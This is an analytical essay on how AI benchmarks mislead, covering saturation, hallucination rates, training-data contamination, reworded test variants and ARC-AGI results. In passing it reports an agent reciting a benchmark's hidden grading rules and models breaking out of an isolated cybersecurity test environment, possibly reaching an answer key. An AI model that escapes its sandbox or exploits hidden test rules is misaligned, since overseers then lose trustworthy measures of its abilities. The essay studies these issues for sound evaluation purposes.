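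A test can become much worse at distinguishing models well before any model scores 100%, because questions that every model answers correctly shrink the gaps between their scores. CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, included 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those and kept the other 40. On these, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models would also solve the 30 easy questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of 6 points.

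Replacing saturated tests makes the differences between models visible again, but it breaks continuity with earlier scores. At the end of September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied on the firm's index with 53 points each. Four weeks later, after the firm had changed several of the tests and their weights, Astra had 57 points and Argon 50. Both results are valid, but they are averages over different mixes of items. Anyone who reads the two editions as one series will see a rise for Astra and a fall for Argon that may not have happened.

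### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of questions that specialists wrote to be hard for language models. Despite its name, it is not an exam that human candidates sit. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced it in the index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the same two organisations that has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge.

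Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The top score is therefore at least 68%, and probably somewhat higher.

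Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of the test. On the knowledge half they scored 58% and 50%, which accounts for the whole four-point gap between their totals. Both models did worse on knowledge than on reasoning, which is at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that language models are best at subject knowledge. This doesn't refute them, because the two halves may not be equally hard, and a specialist can always find a more obscure fact to ask about. But it shows that recall may be a current model's weak point on a hard test.

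Mistakes in the answer key matter more as scores rise. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions. This hardly matters when a model scores 30%, but a model that answered everything correctly would score only 95%, and a model that scored higher would have to be reproducing some of the key's mistakes. Real tests do contain such errors. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it revised questions that had turned out to be ambiguous or erroneous.

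### What accuracy alone hides

The multiple-choice half of the bar exam is scored by the number of right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. A candidate who has no idea of the answer should therefore guess, since one in four blind guesses will be right. GPT-4 could not leave a question blank because the prompt called for a ranking of its top three choices every time, so its score of 75.7% includes an unknown number of guesses. These guesses may not have been blind, since GPT-3.5's second choice was right more often than chance would predict when its first choice was wrong.

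AA-Omniscience measures a model's factual recall separately from its tendency to guess when it can't recall the answer. It has 3,000 questions with no answer options, and models can't search the web. Besides accuracy, the firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a rate of 15%. For every 1,000 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

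| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 | 441 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 | 425 |

Astra is 13 points ahead of Argon on accuracy alone. The firm's overall scores for this test were 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon, close to the result of subtracting wrong answers from right ones. If a wrong answer loses two marks instead of one, Argon leads 350 to 252. The order flips once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 1.14 times the credit for a right one.

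A marking rule also affects whether a test-taker should guess or leave a blank. Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a wrong one loses k marks and a blank scores zero. Someone who is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) marks from answering, so answering raises their expected score only if p is above k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of one mark and 75% with a penalty of three. The right penalty depends on how the answers will be used. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer Astra for its 130 extra right answers, while someone who can't check them has more reason to worry about its 114 extra wrong ones.

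Later results show the same split between models. On the revised test in late October, the hallucination rate was 4% for Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model and a hallucination rate of 59%. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, but the questions had changed, so the drop is not evidence that the model became more cautious.

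The rate alone can also mislead, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model with 90% accuracy and a rate of 60% would give 60 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, fewer than Argon's 75 in September, when its rate was 15%. Users need both the accuracy and the rate to know how many wrong answers to expect.

### What a sitting establishes

GPT-4's multiple-choice result on the bar exam is still good evidence. Two teams gave it official questions and told it to answer as if sitting the exam, and it got about three in four right both times. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs, made no significant difference. On more questions of this kind, GPT-4 could have been expected to score about the same with similar prompts and about five points lower with a bare prompt. The pass was also informative in 2023, because GPT-3.5 had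 failed only a few months earlier.

GPT-4's rate of 75% on the Uniform Bar Exam's multiple-choice questions doesn't measure how often it would have been right about a client's lease. The exam tests general principles, while the client needs the law of a particular state. The client also offers no answer options and may leave out the fact that matters.

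## How leaked questions raise scores

A model may also get an exam question right because that question was in its training data. Contamination means that the training data included test items or close variants of them. Examiners can keep a paper secret until human candidates take the exam, but language models train on a large part of the public web, which includes past papers and benchmark files. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer how many questions leaked and how much the leak raised the score.

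### How test material gets into training

Test material can enter a model's training at either of its two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns from smaller sets of chosen examples and from rewards for good answers.

Exact copies of test questions often enter training data as part of web text. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that new benchmarks spread quickly through code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so a developer who blocks the original file may still collect a copy. Exact copies can also enter post-training data. The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*,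 found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the part used for reward-based training. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

Other training examples have the same content as a test item in different words. Some come from language models that developers use to write practice material. Arena, which compares language models, found reworded test items in several widely used training sets, including CodeAlpaca, 20,000 exercises generated by GPT. Two people can also write the same exercise independently, especially a simple one.

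Sometimes the answers or marking rules leak. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents (models that act through software tools) tasks and marks the results with tests that the agents can't see. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, but the instructions give no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, named all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are standard musical knowledge, so the model could have guessed them. But it listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 6.

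A developer can also give a model practice on a test's format. If a popular benchmark uses questions with four options, the developer can add thousands of other four-option questions to the training data. No test item has leaked, so this isn't contamination, but it can raise the score too.

### The arithmetic of a partial leak

Suppose that a share c of a test's items leaked. The model answers a proportion a of the other items correctly, and a proportion b of the leaked ones. Then

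observed score = (1 − c) · a + c · b

If 30% of the items leaked, and a model gets 60% of the clean items and 95% of the leaked ones right, its score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 95 = 70.5%. The leak added c(b − a) = 0.3 × (95 − 60) = 10.5 points. The same leak would add only 1.5 points for a model that gets 90% of the clean items right, because that model would have solved most of the leaked items anyway.

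An evaluator usually knows only the observed score, which is not enough to work out what the model would have scored without the leak. A complete list of the leaked items would be enough only if those items were as hard as the rest and training on them did not change the model's answers to the other items, and either condition can fail.

### Experiments that plant a leak

Researchers can measure the effect most directly by causing the leak themselves. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch. They mixed up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, into ordinary web text. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to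 near the maximum. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised text without learning mathematics.

A hundred copies of the test set take up a large share of the training data for models of this size. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. For the smallest model, the share was about 20%. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so 100 copies would be a tiny fraction of their data. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but they also lost that advantage sooner with extra training on fresh text. The threshold of 100 copies therefore can't be applied to a commercial model.

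When each word was chosen with more randomness, the scores of heavily contaminated models on questions with long solutions fell by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so randomness should reduce the gain from a leak less on multiple-choice tests.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) planted leaks in two much larger existing models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Singh wrote 2,048 programming problems with four options each, in which the right option depended on a secret that nobody could work out from the problem. For each kind of problem, Singh made two versions of each model and trained one on the secrets for half the problems and the other on the secrets for the other half. For every problem, one version had been trained on the secret and the other hadn't, so differences in difficulty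 between problems can't explain the result.

| Model | Kind of problem | Secret not seen | Secret seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

Without the secret, the models did no better than guessing. Training had shown Gemma each secret 64 times, yet the largest gain, 10.7 points, is what one would expect if it recalled about one in seven and guessed the rest. The size of the gains also depends on settings such as how strongly Singh applied the extra training, so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting these figures.

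In LeakScale, rewording the problems hardly reduced the gains, which still ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. The tasks differed, which may explain why this result looks inconsistent with the MATH experiment. A reworded LeakScale problem still contained the code word that the model had learned to link to an answer, whereas the small models in the MATH experiment had to recognise a whole problem and reproduce a whole solution.

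### Near-duplicates in real training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data to find out how much of it had the same meaning as test items. They converted 260 gigabytes of text, including all of the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then judged the closest matches, counting a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

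By this standard, every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the items from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The problem is less serious than these figures suggest. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is ordinary code that does so. Anyone who learns to program will come across such code, and MBPP tests basic programming.

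Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half whose duplicates were not in the training data. On a separate benchmark of detective puzzles, its score stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", meaning a gain that spreads within a benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that the gain doesn't spread further is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles even before the training.

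The team also tried a dose they considered realistic, with four duplicates of each leaked item per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained without duplicates. However, the team based the dose on its search for MBPP duplicates and had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. On ZebraLogic, reworded duplicates did not clearly raise scores, and one variant lowered the score by more than 8 points.

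Where such gains occur, removing the leaked items doesn't restore the clean score. In the earlier example, suppose the leak also raises accuracy on the other items from 60% to 70%. The observed score is then 77.5%, and dropping the leaked 30% of items lowers it only to 70%, still above the clean 60%.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

In 2023, OpenAI checked GPT-4's exam results by dropping leaked questions. To find them, it removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question and searched for them in the pre-training data, according to the method quoted in AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor called this brittle because it would miss a copy of a question with different names and numbers. Spiesberger and colleagues later applied the same rule to duplicates they had confirmed, and it caught 6.5% of them for Codeforces and 0.3% for MBPP.

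On the LSAT, the check flagged 39% of the questions, and GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 167 when they were removed. The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* objects that nobody has sat the remaining 61% as an exam, and that the removed questions may have been the hardest. If they were, the rise doesn't show that the leak was harmless, though it still suggests that GPT-4's LSAT result didn't come from exact copies alone.

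People without access to the training data can use the dates of test problems to detect a leak. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Newer problems might be somewhat harder, but a gradual rise in difficulty would not cause such a sudden drop around the date when the training data ends. OpenAI had used recent problems for its published Codeforces result, so leaked questions did not inflate that score.

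For tests without dated questions, researchers can write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, known as GSM1k, without help from language models. Other people, shown one new problem among four old ones, picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about as many new problems as old ones.

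Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. But the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, and Phi-2 solved over half of the new problems despite a 6% drop. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop. Its makers are unlikely to have removed the test problems from the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. For these models, a in the formula is close to b.

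### Is leakage getting worse?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, tests four Chinese base models (models that have had only pre-training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test set. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the question, any options or context, and the answer exactly. In one case, the model's copy included a spelling mistake from the original.

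| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| AGIEval, English (exam questions) | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
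| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash trained on several test sets. The effect on its scores is less clear. The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points and Hy3 only 1.3.

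Marking leaked items as wrong gives a lower bound, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. In the earlier example, a model with a clean accuracy of 60% would score 42% under this rule. In the published figures for GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the recited items right and about 86% of the others. If the others were clean and equally hard, the formula puts the inflation at about 5 points, whereas the rule removes 74. The true inflation could be higher than 5 points, because some of the other items may have leaked without the model reciting them perfectly.

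The evidence for acceleration is weaker, because the researchers measured the four base models only once and didn't apply the same method to earlier versions. The agent results do include a comparison over time. While working on the jobs, Kimi K3 stated apparent hidden rules on 1 of 63, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63. That is a clear increase, but only between two models from one company.

### Preparation without a leak

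Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, show that comparisons can go wrong even if no test item has leaked. Around late 2023, developers began to describe pre-training methods that used their knowledge of popular tests, such as adding question-and-answer exercises. To estimate the effect, the researchers tested 56 base models and fitted the equation

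A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Above a threshold c_e, accuracy rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power, and ε is noise. The advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

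The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before the test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. The rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21.

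A further experiment separates the effect of question format from that of leaked questions. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model considers most probable, without listing the options. Newer models had no advantage on these benchmarks when scored this way. They pulled ahead when the researchers rewrote the same questions with listed options, as in MMLU, and their lead on MMLU vanished when the researchers removed its listed options. Practice at choosing from a list would explain this pattern better than memorised questions would.

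Another possible explanation for the GSM8K result is that a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems really is better at mathematics, which would benefit users. Giving every model the same practice before the test removes this real difference along with any artificial one. The method therefore suits researchers comparing ways of building models better than buyers choosing between finished products. It also requires enough practice material and the ability to retrain every model.

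### Detecting a leak from the outside

Only people who have the training data can search its text for leaked questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), an example of careful current practice, compared 1,535 new training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it could not have found an answer that leaked without its question.

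Searches by meaning also miss some matches. Arena found that a common embedding search failed on translated items, while a language model acting as judge did better. In Spiesberger and colleagues' study, the judge still missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which one task formed part of the other.

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can look at the probabilities the model gives to a text. One measure, Min-K%++, averages over the least probable words in a passage, on the theory that a model gives these words higher probabilities if it was trained on the passage. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) note in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* that such scores come with no guarantee of accuracy. Removing leaked questions separately for each model also leaves each model with a different test.

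Liu and colleagues instead select one set of items that appear new to all the models, while limiting the expected share of leaked items in it. In a simulation with four models and a 10% limit, 4% of the items their method kept were leaked, compared with 37% when items were kept if they passed a separate check for every model. However, their method can discard many clean items, and it kept only 45% of them in one test on real text. The guarantee also depends on a sample of known training texts that resemble the leaked items, which is hard to assemble when a model's developer discloses little.

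### Private, new and contamination-resistant tests

Preventing leaks would make detecting them less important, but each remedy blocks only some routes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the routes by what stops them. It also includes answers that a model finds during the test, although this route doesn't involve training.

| Route | What reaches the model | What can stop it |
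|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | Keeping items private, removing copies from training data |
| Derivative | The source behind the item, such as a published case report | Tracking sources, writing items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ends |
| Distributional | A pattern that many items share | Altering items or generating new ones |
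| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the test, reading the record of the model's actions |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct leaks, and not always completely. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the companies that run commercial models in order to test those models. They believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions and the marking.

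Questions written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into that training. But they take work to produce, and the guarantee doesn't extend to models trained later. They also break continuity with earlier scores, as replacements for saturated tests do. An agent with web access may still find the answers online, and isolating the test can fail. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

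Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, it computes internal numbers and needs only some of them to begin its answer. Test makers could publish those numbers instead of the text. Ordinary training needs the full text, so developers could not use it on these questions.

This is still a proposal, and it has large practical problems. Each model has its own internal numbers, so evaluators would have to translate them from one model to another, and errors in translation could look like wrong answers. Evaluators would also need access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give. The method would fail if someone could easily reconstruct the questions. Even if it worked, it would protect only the exact questions, and developers could still train on similar ones.

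### Whether ability benchmarks are safer than exams

Benchmarks named after an ability are no safer from leaks than exams. ERNIE recited 80% of GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, but only 4% of AGIEval's English exam questions and 7% of MMLU. This doesn't mean exams are safe, since the same model recited nothing from MATH-500, and a model can remember an item without reciting it. Leakage probably depends less on the type of test than on how widely the test set has circulated and whether anyone removed it from the training data.

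One advantage of exams is that many examiners write new questions for every sitting, as with the 2024 exam that GAOKAO-Eval used. Builders of ability tests can generate new items by computer, but items from one generator may share a pattern that models can learn. Some ability profiles therefore include a rating of how unusual each item is.

The same exposure can weaken a claim about reasoning more than a claim about knowledge. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the capability that the test is meant to measure. A model that has read the statutes behind a bar exam question has prepared in much the same way as a law student. But if a model has already read the conclusion it must reach on a reasoning benchmark, it may answer correctly without reasoning.

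## What happens when questions are reworded, repeated or new

An evaluator who can't see a model's training data can still change details of a question that should make no difference, such as the names in a story problem, while keeping the reasoning that the answer requires. Anyone who can work out how many apples Anna has left can also work out how many pears Omar has left. If a model gets the first question right but the second wrong, its right answer was weaker evidence that it can do arithmetic than it seemed.

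A model's answers also vary from run to run, so comparing its answers to one question and one reworded version proves little. The evaluator needs to repeat questions as well as reword them. A more demanding option is to build tasks from material that is very unlikely to be in the model's training data.

### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment with reworded questions is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 variants from each template. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as support for the hypothesis that the language models of the time could not do formal mathematical reasoning.

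Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of those models again. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, so a model that can't do one problem will probably get many of its variants wrong, and a simple comparison of averages ignores this. They fitted the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u_t

where p is the chance of a right answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u_t captures how easy template t is for the model. The effect of changing the question is β₁. It differed significantly from zero for 8 of the 20 models.

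That weakens the 2024 conclusion but doesn't overturn it. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result in 20, though the 20 results aren't independent because all the models answered the same questions. The test can also easily miss a real drop of three or four points, because a model that solves 80% of problems like these could score anywhere from about 72% to 88% on a sample of 100 originals.

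More damagingly, the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. When they included this measure in the equation, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. When they had the models write a short program to calculate the answer, the effect disappeared for Phi-2, which suggests that this model could set up the problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

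All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The templates are still in use. *LPDS* (2026), which makes problems harder while preserving their logic, adds names and objects to the templates but keeps the 2024 number ranges.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, built *Humanity's First Exam*, an elementary counterpart to Humanity's Last Exam. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts, more than half of which include an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. Others involve reordering a string of letters or keeping track of where an object has moved.

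The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change things such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The right answer may change, but the task and its difficulty should stay the same.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that models get wrong. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries, and variants had to meet a similar standard with up to seven models. Four people then attempted each seed without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three succeeded, which most did in about a minute. The failure rates therefore apply to known weak spots, and everyday questions would produce fewer errors. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team wrote the prompts, so most of the results are not just the failures the team selected for.

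Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the prompt gets three scores:

pass@1 = c / 6

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Pass@1 is the ordinary score for a single attempt. When four runs are drawn from the six, pass@4 is the chance that at least one is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are right. Family pass^4 is the product of the pass^4 scores for the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 runs are right. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 runs is right.

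If a model gets one prompt right five times out of six, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. If it never fails on the other three prompts in the family, the family also scores 33%. If it fails once in six tries on each of the four prompts, the family scores about 1%.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Same prompt, four runs right (pass^4) | Whole family, 16 runs right (family pass^4) |
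|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on single attempts and average 85.8% on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families. Part of that gap comes from Anthropic's safety filters, which blocked some of Opus's replies and lowered its score by 4.4 points.

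The 40 families of mathematical and algorithmic tasks are the closest to GSM-Symbolic's problems. On these, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, and Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon each scored 97.5%. Rewording elementary problems of this kind no longer leads the best models to make many errors.

### What independent errors would look like

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it would answer all four prompts in a family correctly, with one attempt at each, about 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). Family pass^4 requires four right answers to each of the four prompts, and the same model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five models scored far above 61%, so their errors can't fall at random.

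Failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so there are almost no prompts that it gets right on some runs and wrong on others. It failed about 11 of the 544 prompts on all six runs, and asking it those questions again would probably not help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent, with a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes failed.

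The errors hardly cluster within families, though. The top five models average 95.5% on pass^4. They would average about 83% on whole families if failures on the prompts in a family were independent, and 95.5% if failures always came together in the same families. The actual average is 85.8%, much closer to the lower figure. A model that couldn't identify colours should fail most of the prompts in a colour family, but when one of the better models fails a family, it usually has trouble with one prompt and gets the other three right every time.

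### Why a model fails an easy question

If the original questions have leaked, models may score lower on the variants, but leakage is unlikely to explain much in Humanity's First Exam. Its seed questions were newly written, and the 12 best models' pass^4 scores on seeds and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. In about 8% of wrong answers, however, the model either gave the memorised solution to a well-known puzzle although the prompt had changed a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise. Variants reveal such memorisation only if the change alters the right answer, because otherwise the memorised answer is still correct.

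Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the tested models, assigned these labels. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases, so the percentages are rough but probably not far off.

Some failures look like slips. The judge counted 132 cases of a model making an error in a simple text procedure, and in 42 of them the response reached the correct result and then gave a different final answer. Slips should become rarer when a model has more room to reason before it answers. On mathematical and algorithmic families, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% at a low reasoning setting to 97.5% at a high one, but on vision families it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, so misreading the picture better explains most of the failures.

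A variant may also be harder than the original, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. If an evaluator replaces the correct option in a medical exam question with "none of the above", a doctor who would have recognised the right drug must now be sure that each of the other drugs listed is wrong. A lower score might then mean only that the new question requires more knowledge. In one of the Google team's colour families, the task in the seed is to name the colour of the second letter in every word. A variant changes this to the second consonant, which adds a step.

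Giving the variants to people would be a good check. Zhang and colleagues did this for their replacement GSM8K problems, but Kelly and colleagues gave people only the seeds. They did compare the models with one another. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11 failures. When models from three companies all fail the same variant, the cause is more likely to be the variant itself than something one model memorised.

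A test question may itself be faulty. After the human test, the Google team audited the 251 remaining families and threw out 115, for reasons such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a variant that changed the task. That is a high rate for questions this simple. A later check found that about 3% of the model answers marked wrong might have been correct. One faulty prompt can make a model fail a whole family and lose 0.7 points. This makes little difference to a weak model, but it matters more for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is only 7.6 points short of a perfect score.

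### Invented languages

Reworded questions still resemble familiar ones. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design a test that familiarity would make harder. They described invented languages in ordinary English, with combinations of features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and gave no examples of the desired output. The correct output is an unlikely sequence of words, so a model that only continued with likely sequences would tend to get it wrong.

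The researchers were testing a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that superficial statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a language model does. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule, from up to three wordings of the same instructions. Some tasks required translation into the invented language, while others checked whether a model was using a feature as instructed or just repeating words from the prompt.

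Every rule in these initial results was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two configurations of Qwen, all well behind the current leaders. Zimmerman and colleagues call the result an existence proof. A few clear successes are enough to refute the claim that no model can do this, but they don't show how reliably models do it. The researchers found that the output was still strongly biased toward likely-sounding text. They also say that following such rules is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding.

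### ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are the most prominent attempt to test models on new material. In ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve 100% of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

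Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports using two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories.

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
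|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

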